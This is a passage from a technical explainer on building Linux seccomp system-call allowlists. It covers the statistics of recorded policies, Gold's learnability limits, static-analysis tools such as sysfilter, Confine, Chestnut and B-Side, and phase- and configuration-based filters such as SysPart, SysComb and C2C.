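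To see why, the owner can set aside each of the 50 runs in turn and treat it as the next run after the other 49. An operation in that run is new only if it appears in none of the others, so each operation that appeared in exactly one run counts as new once, and no other operation does. That makes five new operations over 50 trials. This estimates what a 50th run adds to 49, which differs only slightly from what a 51st adds to 50.

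The estimate counts operations, but an owner usually cares about how many runs will fail. If the five operations came from five different runs, five of the 50 trials would have failed, a rate of 10%. If all five came from the same run, perhaps because a recovery routine made five unusual calls together, only one trial would have failed, a rate of about 2%.

This calculation requires a separate record for each run. A recorder that merges runs into one profile, as `oci-seccomp-bpf-hook` does when it uses an earlier profile as a baseline, keeps the list of calls but not the number of runs in which each appeared. An owner who wants the estimate has to save each run's profile before merging.

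The other method tests a finished policy by turning it on and counting runs until something is blocked. Suppose 300 independent runs pass without a denial. If the true share of runs with a denial is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300. For *p* = 1%, that is about 4.9%, and it is lower for higher rates. The owner can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, which could still mean almost 10 failed runs in 1,000.

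As a rule of thumb, the limit is three divided by the number of runs:

| Runs without a denial | Upper limit on the denial rate (95% confidence) | Failed runs this permits in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The test runs must be new, because a policy built from the training runs allows everything those runs did. If a denial occurs and the owner adds the missing rule, the count restarts from zero because the policy has changed.

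The first row applies to Wan and colleagues' 30 use cases. Even if these had been a random sample of how people use the containers, seeing no denials would have been compatible with a failure rate of nearly one in ten. The use cases largely repeated the training workload, so they support an even weaker conclusion.

Tests are also quite likely to miss a rare fault. Suppose one upload in 2,000 leaves a half-written thumbnail, the service needs `ftruncate` to recover, and the policy omits that call. The chance that 300 test uploads contain no such case is 0.9995^300, or about 86%. At 10,000 uploads a day, the finished service would fail to recover about five times a day.

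### When future runs are different

Both calculations assume that future runs resemble the recorded ones, roughly as if all were random draws from the same collection. Runs from a test generator don't meet this condition if people will use the program differently. For example, DroidMate never logged in during its 50 sessions on eBay, so the Good-Turing estimate from those sessions would predict what a 51st session without a login will find, but not what the app does when a user logs in.

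Rare error paths are a problem even when the owner records real use, because errors tend to cluster. A disk may have plenty of free space throughout the recording and then fill up one afternoon. Every upload after that runs the service's code for failed writes. The denial rate that afternoon could be close to 100%, even if the true rate over the recorded period was far below 1%.

An update replaces the program that the owner observed. Jamrozik compared two versions of Snapchat, exploring each for two hours. The newer version called only two more sensitive methods in total, but seven of the methods it called were absent from the older recording, including one that read the user's phone number. Some of the differences might have come from chance in the exploration, but several clearly reflected changes in the app, such as a newer way of recording sound. No number of runs of the old version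 can provide a statistical limit on the number of new calls after an update. Jamrozik proposes mining the sandbox again after each major update that needs access to new resources.

A new configuration can cause a program to make new system calls even if the program itself hasn't changed. Forrest and colleagues reran their standard messages for each version of the operating system and each variant of `sendmail`'s configuration file, because they wanted a database that matched the exact conditions of use. Moving to different hardware can also add a call, for example when the program reads the clock. Changing the task can matter even more than changing the machine, especially for coding agents, whose users ask for something different each time.

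An owner can deal with known differences by recording the program separately under each condition, such as a full disk, a failed network connection or an alternative configuration file. Forrest and colleagues did this when they listed the sources of variation in email. It improves the policy, but the statistics then describe the owner's chosen mixture of tests, which will probably differ from the mixture in later use.

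### What examples alone can teach

Some kinds of rule can't be learned from recorded runs, even with an unlimited number of them. E. Mark Gold proved the relevant result in 1967 while studying how somebody could learn a language from examples. In his model, a learner receives correct sentences one at a time and guesses the language after each. Sentences may repeat, but every correct sentence eventually appears. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes. Gold called this identification in the limit.

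For a policy, the "language" is the set of operations the program performs under some fixed conditions, and the "sentences" are the operations in the recording. Learning is easy if the policy is a list of call numbers, because Linux has only a few hundred calls and the learner can guess that the target set is the calls seen so far. Once every call in the target set has appeared, the guess is correct and stays correct.

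However, the learner can't tell when this happens. Once a recording contains 70 different calls, it could come from a program that uses only those 70 or from one that uses a 71st but hasn't made it yet. Gold's model guarantees only that the guess will eventually be right, but an owner needs to know when it is.

Richer rules are harder to learn. Gold showed that no learner can succeed with every language in a collection that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. Suppose the correct rule might be any finite list of file names or the pattern `/tmp/conf*`, and treat names as if they could have any length. If the only example is `/tmp/conf1`, repeated over and over, a learner that always succeeds must eventually guess the list containing only that name, because that list is one of the possible rules. Once it does, the examples switch to `/tmp/conf2` until the learner guesses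 the list of two names, and so on through every name that fits the pattern. The examples all fit `/tmp/conf*` and eventually include every matching name, but the learner keeps changing its guess and never settles on the pattern.

A learner could avoid this by inferring a pattern early, but its rule would then be too broad whenever the correct rule was a short list. No later example would correct the rule, because it would already permit everything in the recording.

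A learner cannot in practice memorise every possible file name. Names have a maximum length, so there are finitely many, but the previous section counted 57 billion for a single kind of temporary file. Rules about whole sequences of calls have the same problem if the sequences can have any length. Forrest and colleagues avoided it by looking at short windows. With about 180 calls and a window of six, there are at most 180 × 180 × 5 = 162,000 possible patterns.

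In practice, tools avoid Gold's result by restricting the rules they consider. An AppArmor administrator who chooses a wildcard, or a designer who makes a recorder keep only call names, adds information that isn't in the recording. Examples of what a program must not do also help. Gold found that a learner can identify far richer collections of languages if it also receives incorrect sentences labelled as such. Choosing Deny in `aa-logprof` supplies such an example, but a recorder running by itself never receives one.

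## How does static analysis find the calls a program could make?

The web server Nginx can cache files and delete old ones when the cache is full. It deletes them with `unlink`, a system call it doesn't otherwise use in normal operation. *Confine* (Rostamipoor, Ghavamnia and Polychronakis) gives this as an example of a call that a recording would probably miss. Recording for longer wouldn't help unless the tests requested enough different files to fill the cache. Static analysis can find the call because it examines Nginx's code, including the parts that don't run during a recording.

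The approach goes back to David Wagner and Drew Dean, who used it in 2001 to detect intrusions. According to DeMarinis and colleagues, they modelled the order in which a program could make its calls as a nondeterministic finite automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows that each represent a call. If a running program makes a call that matches no available arrow, something has probably taken it over. Using the method required recompiling the program and its shared libraries.

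Most later tools compute only the set of possible calls, not their order. A seccomp filter couldn't use the order anyway, because it keeps no record of earlier calls.

### The algorithm

The tools differ in detail, but those that work on compiled programs do roughly the following:

1. **Load the program and its libraries.** The tool reads the program's list of required libraries, then the lists in those libraries, until no new names appear. It translates the machine code back into instructions and works out where each function begins and ends.
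2. **Find the system-call instructions.** On 64-bit PCs, the instruction is named `syscall`.
3. **Recover the call numbers.** When `syscall` runs, the processor register `rax` holds the number of the requested call. The tool traces back through the code to find which numbers could be there.
4. **Build the call graph.** Starting from the program's entry points, the tool adds every function that those functions can call, then every function that these can call, and so on. The entry points include functions that run automatically when a program or library starts up or shuts down.
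5. **Collect the numbers.** The reachable set contains the numbers from every function in the graph.
6. **Write the filter.** The filter is an allowlist of these numbers.

The fourth step is necessary because the C library contains code for almost every system call. If the tool collected numbers from the whole library, the resulting policy would allow almost every call.

The first step is hard because no method can perfectly separate instructions from data in every possible program. In practice, the common compilers GCC and LLVM keep the two apart. They also store error-handling tables, from which a tool can read function boundaries.

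The last step also needs care because the same number can refer to different calls. Number 102 is `getuid` on 64-bit PCs, which harmlessly returns the user's identity. In the older 32-bit convention it is `socketcall`, which gives access to the network. The filter built by DeMarinis and colleagues therefore checks the processor architecture before the call number.

### Recovering a call number

Usually, an instruction just before `syscall` puts a fixed number into `rax`, so the third step, finding that number, is easy. It is harder when the program has a wrapper, a single function that receives the number as an argument and makes many different calls. The C library has one, also named `syscall`, and programs can define their own.

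Suppose the thumbnail service contains this code, where `mov a, b` copies `b` into `a`, and `edi` is the lower half of the register `rdi`:

```
start:
    call recover
    ret

recover:
    mov  edi, 77        ; 77 is ftruncate
    mov  esi, 5         ; the open file
    mov  edx, 0         ; its new length
    call raw_call
    ret

convert:
    mov  edi, 59        ; 59 is execve
    ...                 ; the program to start
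    call raw_call
    ret

raw_call:
    mov  rax, rdi       ; the call number
    mov  rdi, rsi       ; the call's arguments
    mov  rsi, rdx
    mov  rdx, rcx
    syscall
    ret
```

The only `syscall` instruction is in `raw_call`. The tool searches backwards from it for the instruction that last changed `rax` and finds `mov rax, rdi`. It now needs the value `rdi` had at that point. Nothing earlier in `raw_call` changes `rdi`, so the system-call number must come from whichever function called `raw_call`.

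The tool then continues the search in the callers. In `recover`, `rdi` is 77, so that function can make the `ftruncate` call. In `convert`, it is 59, so that function can make the `execve` call.

The tool must assign these system-call numbers to `recover` and `convert`, not to `raw_call`. The entry point `start` reaches `raw_call` through `recover`, so if the tool assigned both numbers to `raw_call`, the filter would allow `execve` even though nothing calls `convert`. With the numbers assigned to the callers, the filter for this fragment allows only `ftruncate`.

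sysfilter, the tool by DeMarinis and colleagues, doesn't follow numbers from one function to another in general. It makes an exception for the C library's `syscall` function, whose direct callers it examines in the same way as above. If code in the call graph stores the address of that function, there could be callers it can't identify, so it stops or issues a warning. In the Debian study, DeMarinis and colleagues found two programs with general-purpose wrappers of their own for which it couldn't construct a set at all, the machine emulator Qemu and the testing tool stress-ng.

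The number may also pass through memory, where a search that follows only registers cannot trace it. For example, a caller could write 77 to the stack, an area of memory for temporary values, and `raw_call` could load it with `mov rax, [rsp+8]`. Thévenon and colleagues point out that Go wrappers pass arguments this way.

Their tool, B-Side, handles this with symbolic execution, which works through the instructions using symbols for unknown values. If `rdi` starts as the symbol *x*, then after `mov rax, rdi` the register `rax` also contains *x*. The tool can also follow *x* through memory.

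B-Side starts with a short stretch of code just before `syscall` and executes it symbolically. If `rax` still contains a symbol at the end, B-Side starts again from an earlier point. Once the stretch includes the instruction that sets the system-call number, `rax` contains that number, and B-Side stops searching along that path. It repeats this for the other paths that lead to the same `syscall`.

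Running forwards avoids a problem with functions that are called from many places. Suppose a program sets the system-call number, copies some data with `memcpy`, and then makes the system call. A search that went backwards into `memcpy` would reach its start and then have to consider every place that calls it, possibly thousands. In a forward run, `memcpy` returns to the place that called it.

To recognise wrappers, B-Side first quickly searches the function that contains `syscall` for the system-call number. If it doesn't find one, it runs the function symbolically from its beginning. If `rax` is still symbolic when execution reaches `syscall`, B-Side treats the function as a wrapper, notes which argument holds the number, and searches from the callers instead.

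### Indirect calls

In the example, `call recover` names its target, so the tool can add an arrow from `start` to `recover`. An indirect call takes its target from a register or memory, so the instruction doesn't show where the call will go.

Suppose the thumbnail service's image library has a table with the addresses of three functions, `decode_jpeg`, `decode_png` and `convert`. The library reads the first few bytes of a photograph and calls the matching function through the table. The owner accepts only JPEG files, but the code doesn't include that restriction. The tool must assume the call could go to `convert`, which can lead to `execve`, so it adds `execve` to the reachable set.

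A tool may have to assume that the call could reach many functions outside this table. To rule them out, it would need to work out every value that the register could hold. Points-to analysis attempts this by computing which memory locations each pointer could refer to. No analysis can do this exactly for every program, and even approximate answers can take too long to compute for large programs.

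sysfilter uses a simpler rule. An indirect call can only go to a function whose address the program has stored or passed somewhere, so the tool treats every such *address-taken* function as a possible target. Let D be the functions reachable from the entry points through direct calls, and let A be the address-taken functions together with everything they call directly. Every function that can run is then in D ∪ A (in D, in A or in both).

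This set is usually too large, so sysfilter removes an address-taken function if only unreachable code takes its address. Suppose the address of `convert` appears only in `add_formats`, a function that nothing calls. Then sysfilter can remove `convert`, and perhaps the functions that only `convert` calls. It repeats this until nothing is left to remove.

Tables in a program's data are harder to prune because the tool has to find where each table begins and ends. It can get these boundaries from the symbol table, a list of names and positions that developers often strip from finished programs. DeMarinis and colleagues give an example with 11 functions, of which sysfilter keeps five with symbols and eight without them.

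B-Side works in the opposite direction. It starts with the code reachable from the entry point and collects the function addresses that this code loads. It adds those functions as possible targets of the indirect calls, then repeats the search in the newly reachable code until it finds no more addresses. The result can be smaller than sysfilter's. For example, if two unused functions take each other's address, sysfilter's pruning keeps both, but B-Side adds neither. However, Thévenon and colleagues describe only addresses that instructions load directly, so it isn't clear how B-Side would treat the decoders in the image library if their addresses appeared only in a data table.

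If the source code is available, a tool can also compare types. *Automating Seccomp Filter Generation for Linux Applications* (Canella, Werner and colleagues, 2020) presents Chestnut, which includes a modified compiler. The compiler treats a function as a possible target of an indirect call if their types match, meaning they have the same kinds of arguments and result. This excludes many functions, but not `convert`, which must have the same type as the other decoders to be in their table. The rule can fail in C, where a programmer can tell the compiler to treat a function as if it had a different type.

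Type matching is also fast. Canella and colleagues report that their compiler processed Nginx up to 73 times faster than an earlier tool that used points-to analysis.

### Libraries loaded by name

A program can also load a library at run time by passing the library's name to the function `dlopen`, and then look up functions in it by name with `dlsym`. Programs often load plugins this way, and a library loaded like this doesn't have to appear in the list that the tool reads in the first step.

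If the tool doesn't analyse the library, the call graph omits all of the library's functions. The graph may also omit functions in libraries that the tool did analyse. Suppose the thumbnail service loads a plugin for a new image format, and the plugin uses a C library function that nothing else in the service needs. The tool analysed that function but classified it as unreachable, so the filter may block its system calls.

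A tool can read the name when it is a fixed piece of text in the code. In the Debian study, sysfilter could determine about 89% of the names passed to `dlsym` but only about 37% of those passed to `dlopen`. Some names aren't in the code because they come from a configuration file or from the user.

Even the C library loads code by name. To look up users or network addresses, it reads the file `nsswitch.conf` and loads the libraries for the methods listed there. sysfilter reads the same file and adds those libraries to the analysis. If the administrator later switches to another method, the program may load a library that sysfilter never examined.

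For other programs, the owner can give sysfilter a list of additional libraries. B-Side also relies on the user to identify them. Thévenon and colleagues consider this acceptable because fewer than 10% of the 557 programs they studied used `dlopen`. Rostamipoor and colleagues cite a lower figure, about 3% of 3,174 programs, from a 2019 study by Quach and Prakash. Every program in that study that loaded libraries this way did so at startup.

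Their tool, Confine, uses that pattern. It runs the container and reads from the kernel which libraries each process has loaded. This finds plugins that load at start-up without anyone having to list them, but it can miss plugins that load later.

### How the tools differ

Confine must identify the programs a container runs as well as the libraries it uses. A container for the database MongoDB, for instance, starts the command shell `bash` and the utilities `chown`, `find`, `id` and `numactl` before the database itself. The image contains many more programs, and Rostamipoor and colleagues found that analysing all of them would leave fewer than 80 calls to block. Confine therefore monitors the container for 30 seconds by default and analyses only the programs that start in that time. If a program starts others later, the developer has to list them.

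Confine builds a detailed call graph only for the C library. It analyzes the library's source code to record which system calls each function can lead to. It handles indirect calls by keeping the system calls of every function whose address is taken. It then checks which C library functions each program and its other libraries import, and allows the corresponding system calls, even if the code that uses a function could never run. It also disassembles the programs to find any system calls that bypass the C library. Mapping the C library's functions to system calls takes some effort, but Confine can reuse the result for every container with the same version of the library.

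Confine can also limit arguments. If it can find every value that a program passes for a numerical argument, its filter allows only those values. The `clone` call, which creates processes and threads, accepts 53 flags and signals, but the 27 containers in the study used only three combinations of them. None of the containers could run without `clone`, but Confine could restrict its arguments in all 27.

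Chestnut has three components. A compiler works on C source code, and a separate analyser handles compiled programs. An optional third component runs the program, records its calls and adds any that the static analysis missed. It can also remove calls that didn't occur in the recording, but the policy then has the same risk of false denials as any other mined policy.

The analyser for compiled programs searches backwards from each `syscall` instruction, through at most 30 instructions in the published tests. It relies on angr, a widely used program-analysis framework, for the call graph. Canella and colleagues assume that the program loads no libraries by name and starts no other programs. If it does either, they recommend the recording component.

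After static analysis of the source code, Abhaya (Pailoor, Wang and colleagues, 2020) also searches for the tightest policy that the chosen policy language can express without blocking anything the program needs. This is useful on OpenBSD because `pledge` allows calls in predefined groups, so a policy often can't match the set of reachable calls exactly.

| Tool | Input | Finding call numbers | Indirect calls | Main assumption | Reported result |
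|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sysfilter | Compiled program and libraries | Search within one function, plus callers of the C library's `syscall` | All address-taken functions, then pruning | Position-independent code with readable function boundaries | Median of 90 out of 347 calls allowed |
| Confine | Container image and C library source | Map from C library functions to calls | Keeps calls of all address-taken C library functions | Every program starts within 30 seconds or is on the developer's list | More than 145 of 335 calls blocked on average |
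| Chestnut, compiler | C source code | Fixed numbers in the compiler's internal code | Functions of matching type | Correctly typed program | 302 of 349 calls blocked on average |
| Chestnut, analyser | Compiled program and libraries | Search through up to 30 instructions | angr's graph | angr's graph is complete, with no late-loaded libraries or child programs | 288 of 349 calls blocked on average |
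| B-Side | Compiled program and libraries | Symbolic execution across functions | Addresses taken in reachable code | Correct disassembly, and a complete list of late-loaded libraries | Average of 43 calls allowed |

Position-independent code works wherever the system places it in memory. sysfilter requires it because such programs contain a record of every place where the system must fill in a function's address, and sysfilter uses those records to find address-taken functions.

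The figures in the last column can't be used to rank the tools because each comes from different programs. In the broadest test, DeMarinis and colleagues ran sysfilter on 33,829 Debian programs, and it produced a result for 30,398, about 90%. A tenth of the programs had sets of more than 145 calls, and the largest set had 215.

Chestnut's averages come from 18 programs, ten of which are small utilities such as `true` and `pwd`. The compiler allowed an average of about 18 calls for those ten and about 84 for the other eight, which include Nginx and the database Redis. The analyser allowed about 35 for the small utilities and 94 for the others. A server's owner can therefore expect the filter to block about 265 calls with the compiler or 255 with the analyser, somewhat fewer than the overall averages suggest.

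B-Side's average of 43 covers only the 441 of 557 programs that it finished analysing. Most of the others were dynamically linked programs that exceeded the three-hour limit. The sample is also unusual because Thévenon and colleagues selected programs that contain a `syscall` instruction themselves, whereas most programs make system calls through the C library. Among the 214 dynamically linked programs that B-Side finished, the average was 55.

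Confine blocks fewer calls partly because its basic filter covers a whole container, including the scripts and utilities that prepare the container. Confine can apply a second, stricter filter when the main application starts.

The time at which a filter takes effect also matters for a single program. Nearly every program in the Debian study had at least 40 calls in its set, even `/bin/false`, which only reports failure. Those calls come mainly from code that loads libraries before the program's own work begins. Chestnut's compiler counts only the calls a program can make from its main function onwards, and found three for the similarly trivial `true`.

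### When there are no false denials

DeMarinis and colleagues say their results are complete, meaning they include every call the program could make with any input. Rostamipoor and colleagues also describe the results of static analysis as "guaranteed to be sound". Thévenon and colleagues disagree, writing that no existing tool for compiled programs, including their own, can fully guarantee that it finds every call.

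The guarantee does follow if certain assumptions hold. Take any system call that the program makes while running normally. It comes from a `syscall` instruction somewhere in the code. The filter will allow it if all of these are true:

- **The tool analysed that instruction.** This fails if the instruction is in a library that the program loads by name and nobody listed, or in code that the program generates as it runs. It also fails if the tool mistakes instructions for data.
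- **The call graph contains the function.** The address-taken rule ensures this if the tool finds every stored address and every entry point. Type matching also requires the program to respect its declared types.
- **The tool found every number that could be in `rax`.** A wrapper it doesn't recognise, or a number that passes through memory, can break this condition. If the tool stops and reports the problem, the owner gets no policy, but also no false denial.
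- **The code and its surroundings are the same as during the analysis.** An updated library can make new calls, and a changed configuration file can lead the program to load another library.
- **The filter applies only to programs that the tool analysed.** A child program inherits the filter and may need calls that its parent doesn't.

If the filter also restricts arguments, the tool must find every possible value of those arguments too. Otherwise, the filter could allow `clone` but block the one combination of flags that a rarely used error routine passes.

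Under these conditions, the policy allows every operation the code can perform. It blocks an operation in the intended set only if the program has no code for it and so would never attempt it. The conditions don't limit excess permissions, so a filter that allowed every system call would also meet them.

Confine's claim is weaker than it sounds because Confine chooses which programs to analyze by watching the container for 30 seconds. The static analysis may be sound for those programs, but if a maintenance script first runs later and nobody has listed it, the filter may block the script's calls, much as a mined policy would.

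Chestnut's recordings show that these assumptions can fail in ordinary programs. Its analyser missed 13 calls that the database SQLite made in testing, and four that Nginx made. The compiler missed calls too, including `clone`, which one C library implements in hand-written assembly that the compiler pass doesn't read. Canella and colleagues attribute these gaps to their prototype and say that a full implementation could close them. But without the recordings, the owner would have had no warning that the lists were incomplete.

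sysfilter did better in its own tests. DeMarinis and colleagues applied its filters to 411 programs and ran about 38,500 tests from the programs' own test suites, and all of them passed. They left out tests in which a program had to start arbitrary external programs, which the filters weren't designed to handle.

Both results depend on running the programs, so they share the main weakness of a recording. If a test suite never fills Nginx's cache, it will pass whether or not the filter allows `unlink`.

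## Can a policy be cut down by configuration or by phase of execution?

The Apache web server needs some system calls only while it starts up, when it reads its configuration, attaches to a network port with `bind` and `listen`, and creates worker processes. The workers then run a loop that reads requests and sends replies, often for months. A whole-life list covers everything a program may do between starting and exiting, so it has to include the start-up calls and still allows them when an attacker's request arrives months later.

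A single list of allowed system calls for a whole program includes calls needed only in one phase of execution and calls used only by options that the administrator has switched off. Researchers have tried to shorten the list by withdrawing calls once their phase is over and by leaving out calls that the program can't make under its current configuration.

### Start-up and serving

Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues, in *Temporal System Call Specialization for Attack Surface Reduction* (2020), divide a server's execution into initialisation and serving. Their tool analyses source code to find which system calls the server can reach. For the serving phase, it starts from the function where serving begins instead of the program's entry point. Someone has to name that function, which in Apache is `child_main`, where each new worker begins. There the server installs a seccomp filter that blocks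 the calls it no longer needs.

Let R(*p*) be the set of system calls that a program can still make from point *p*. If the program can get from *p* to *q*, any call it can make from *q* is also possible from *p*, so R(*q*) is contained in R(*p*). This set can therefore shrink but never grow as the program runs. That suits seccomp, because a process can add filters but can't remove them, and the kernel applies the stricter result when two filters differ. The set doesn't shrink inside a loop, because every point in the loop can reach every other and so has the same R.

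How much a policy shrinks depends on the precision of the call graph. At one indirect call in Apache, the standard points-to analysis reported 136 possible targets, only seven of which could run. Ghavamnia and colleagues prune such targets by argument type and by stored address, much as other tools do. Without this pruning, `execve` would have stayed on the list of system calls Apache may make while serving requests, partly because of a logging function that the server never calls in that configuration.

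Of the 333 system calls in the kernel tested, the policy for Apache's whole run allowed 105, and the policy for its serving phase allowed 79. The number fell from 127 to 85 for the name server Bind, but only from 104 to 97 for Nginx. The seven calls removed for Nginx include `execve`, so removing even a few calls can matter.

A filter applied in a later phase doesn't undo what the program did earlier. The thumbnail service's crash reporter opens its unwanted connection at start-up. If no later code needs `socket`, a serving-phase filter can block that call, but the connection is already open and the reporter can keep sending data over it with `write`.

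### Finding the transition in a compiled program

*SysPart* (Rajagopalan, Kleftogiorgos and colleagues, 2023) looks for the transition automatically, without source code. It assumes that a server does its work in a main loop, which it enters once and where it spends most of its time. SysPart disassembles the program and its libraries and finds all the loops. It then runs the server, measures how long each thread spends in each outermost loop, and picks the loop that runs longest. It places the filter just before that loop. For all six servers in the study, starting the server and leaving it idle was enough to find the main loop, because servers wait for requests inside it.

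SysPart does this for each thread, which would be tedious to do by hand. In Memcached, a server that keeps data in memory, SysPart found six loops besides the one that handles requests. If only the request thread had a filter, an attacker who controlled that thread could try to get an unfiltered thread to make a system call that the filter forbids.

Rajagopalan and colleagues also repaired several faults in the earlier tool and ran both on the same servers. These are the numbers of calls each tool allowed from the start of the main function and from the start of serving:

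| Server | Source-code tool, from main | Source-code tool, serving | SysPart, from main | SysPart, main loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache | 94 | 80 | 92 | 92 |
| Bind | 100 | 83 | 112 | 103 |
| Lighttpd | 95 | 76 | 95 | 93 |
| Memcached | 100 | 85 | 98 | 85 |
| Nginx | 109 | 100 | 108 | 104 |
| Redis | 91 | 83 | 92 | 85 |

Restricting system calls by phase removed about 14 calls on average with source code and about six with SysPart, which works without it and removed none from Apache. Finding the loop was evidently easier than working out which functions it could call. Without source code, SysPart often can't determine which functions an indirect call inside the loop could reach, so it keeps many start-up functions in the serving set.

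Some of the difference, though, is calls that the servers need. In Bind, the function that marks the serving phase eventually returns, and the clean-up code after it calls `epoll_ctl`. The source-code tool left that code out, so its filter killed Bind during shutdown. Ghavamnia and colleagues tested each server with 100 client requests and found no errors, but requests alone wouldn't reveal a fault in shutdown. They also counted one server as protected from an old kernel bug because its filter blocked `epoll_ctl`. That server was evidently Bind, so the protection came from blocking a call it needs. SysPart avoids the problem by following the code that runs after the loop, including clean-up functions.

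The automatic method still depends on configuration. Nginx has a different main loop when it works as a proxy or a cache instead of a web server, so the owner has to run SysPart with the settings the server will use. Settings can also make a server load more libraries, which the source-code tool ignores. Apache's encryption module and the libraries it brings in need 14 system calls that the rest of the server doesn't, and a filter that leaves them out can break encrypted connections.

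### More than two phases

DynBox, another system from 2023, shortens the list at more points. It tracks the program's progress as it runs and removes a call once the program has passed the last stage that needs it. This helps if start-up has distinct steps, for example if a server finishes creating processes well before it finishes opening files. DynBox can't divide a loop this way, because the program will need a call made in each iteration again in the next.

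To shorten the list further inside a loop, a tool must be able to restore permissions it has removed. *SysComb* (Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues, 2026) does this with eBPF and identifies three obstacles in earlier designs. Some designs, such as temporal specialisation, require changes to the application so that it can switch filters. SysPart needs no source code, but it relies on seccomp and still has to insert the code that installs the filters into the compiled program. Other designs need a modified kernel, which has to be patched again for each update. The rest leave enforcement to a monitoring program outside the kernel, and some of these monitors react only after the forbidden call has run.

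A developer using SysComb lists transition points, which are functions or addresses where a thread enters a new state. An eBPF program runs whenever a thread reaches one and records the new state in a table. A second eBPF program runs at each system call and makes the call fail if it isn't on the list of calls allowed in the thread's current state. SysComb doesn't change the application or the kernel's own code, but loading the eBPF programs requires administrator rights.

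SysComb has two modes. Suppose a small web server uses `bind` at start-up, then alternates between waiting for a client with `accept` and answering it with `read` and `write`. In *least-privilege* mode, each state allows only its own calls, so the server can't use `write` while it waits. In *seccomp-like* mode, each state must also allow the calls used in later states. Start-up therefore allows all four calls, and waiting and answering both allow `accept`, `read` and `write` because each leads to the other.

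Rossi and colleagues divided nine servers into four states and compared the lists with a single list for the whole run. The average reductions were:

| State | Seccomp-like | Least-privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | none | 35% |
| Waiting for connections | 12% | 48% |
| Serving a request | 21% | 22% |
| Clean-up | 76% | 76% |

The modes hardly differ while the server is handling a request, which is when it processes an attacker's data. Least-privilege mode allows fewer calls while the server starts or waits, but an attacker who controls the program may be able to get around this restriction. SysComb checks each transition against a graph of recorded transitions, so the attacker can't jump to an arbitrary state. But they can follow permitted transitions and eventually gain access to the calls of every state reachable from the current one, which are the calls seccomp-like mode would have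 allowed from the start. Least-privilege mode therefore makes the attack more complicated but doesn't permanently block any call that seccomp-like mode allows.

The switching takes some time. A very short system call took 166 nanoseconds without a filter, 217 with seccomp and 487 with SysComb set to block forbidden calls. Rossi and colleagues emphasise that Bind's response time rose by only 0.68% compared with seccomp, but they measured a larger rise for Nginx, whose 90th-percentile response time went from 7.41 to 8.41 milliseconds, about 13%.

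SysComb's lists in these tests are mined policies, one for each state. They come from running the servers' test suites, which covered 79.3% of the code on average. The servers later passed these suites under SysComb's filters, but the same tests had produced the lists. Splitting the recording into states can also cause new false denials. If the tests make a call while the server starts but never while it serves, least-privilege mode blocks the call during serving, even though a single mined list would have allowed it. SysComb also treats any transition it didn't record as a sign of an attack, so a rare transition can cause a false denial.

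An owner can avoid the gaps in the recording by loading lists from static analysis into SysComb instead, but the transition points still have to be right. SysComb also has difficulty with languages such as Go, which run many lightweight threads on one operating-system thread, because it keeps only one state per operating-system thread.

### Removing features that are switched off

Debloating means removing or disabling code that an installation doesn't use. Deleting an unused library function leaves an attacker less code to reuse, but it doesn't block the system call that the function made, because injected code can contain its own `syscall` instruction. A debloating tool can still supply a filter if it identifies the system calls that only unused code makes. Ghavamnia and colleagues produced their whole-life lists this way, from the library functions that each server could reach.

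*C2C* (Ghavamnia, Palit and Polychronakis, 2022) extends this to configuration options. For example, the download program Wget uses `execve` only if the user asks for an external program to supply passwords. An ordinary call graph includes that call whether the option is on or off.

C2C needs two pieces of information from the developer: which data types hold the configuration, and where the program finishes reading it. It then works as follows:

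1. During compilation, it finds the branches in the code that depend on a configuration value and adds code to record those values.
2. When the program starts, it reads its configuration as usual, and the added code works out which branches the values rule out.
3. C2C removes those branches from the call graph, together with any functions that nothing else can reach.
4. Before the program begins processing input, C2C installs a filter without the calls that only the removed code needed.

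C2C keeps both sides of a branch it can't settle. For example, Nginx compresses a reply only if it is longer than a configured minimum, and C2C can't know the reply's length in advance. The policy may therefore allow system calls the program doesn't need. It also allows more calls if the developer forgets to list one of the data types, so that mistake doesn't block a call the program needs.

Wget's list fell from 92 calls to 78 and lost `execve` when it ran with no options, but stayed at 92 with the password option on. The archive program Tar went from 97 calls to 73 when it only tested an archive's label. Tar's other lists kept `execve`, which it uses to reach archives on remote machines, because C2C couldn't interpret how Tar stores the relevant option. The analysis also slows start-up, and the database PostgreSQL took about 100 seconds to start.

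Slim, formerly DockerSlim, watches a container run instead of analysing branches, then builds an image without the files the container didn't use. It also writes seccomp and AppArmor profiles from the same observations. If the container never uses a command shell during the recording, the new image may not contain one, so an attacker who can call `execve` has fewer programs to run. As with other recordings, the run can miss something the container needs later, but the mistake takes more work to repair. If the thumbnail service needs an omitted file during recovery, the owner has to rebuild the image, because adding a rule to the profile won't restore the file.

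### One server with three lists

Ghavamnia and colleagues tested C2C on Apache with the settings from a ready-made WordPress container, which makes it possible to follow one server through all three lists:

| List | Calls allowed | `execve` | What the list assumes | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-life | 111 | Allowed | The analysis covers all the code that can run | A new library makes another call |
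| Serving phase | 103 | Allowed | Nothing after the transition needs a start-up call | The server has to repeat a start-up step |
| Serving phase with this configuration | 97 | Blocked | Options keep the values they had when the filter was installed | Somebody switches on an option without restarting |

The serving phase keeps `execve` because Apache's encryption module can start an external program to obtain random numbers, and that code is reachable while Apache serves requests. The code runs only if `SSLRandomSeed` is set to `exec`. None of the production containers that Ghavamnia and colleagues examined used that value, so C2C could remove `execve` and five other calls. The 2020 study had already removed `execve` from Apache's serving list, but with a configuration that didn't need the call after start-up.

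If the administrator later changes the setting to `exec` and fully restarts the server, C2C reads the new value and leaves `execve` on the list of allowed calls. But if the server rereads its settings while running, the new option fails, because a seccomp filter already in force can't be loosened to allow the call again.

An attacker with write access to the configuration file could also turn on the option, force Apache to restart, and obtain a filter that allows `execve`. Ghavamnia and colleagues recommend removing write permission from the file before the server starts.

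Some programs don't settle their configuration before they receive untrusted input. The file server Vsftpd reads its options when a client's request arrives, so C2C couldn't decide beforehand what to block. Ghavamnia and colleagues studied the code and concluded that Vsftpd's developers could easily change it to read the options first.

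## What happens when the program runs code that was not analysed?

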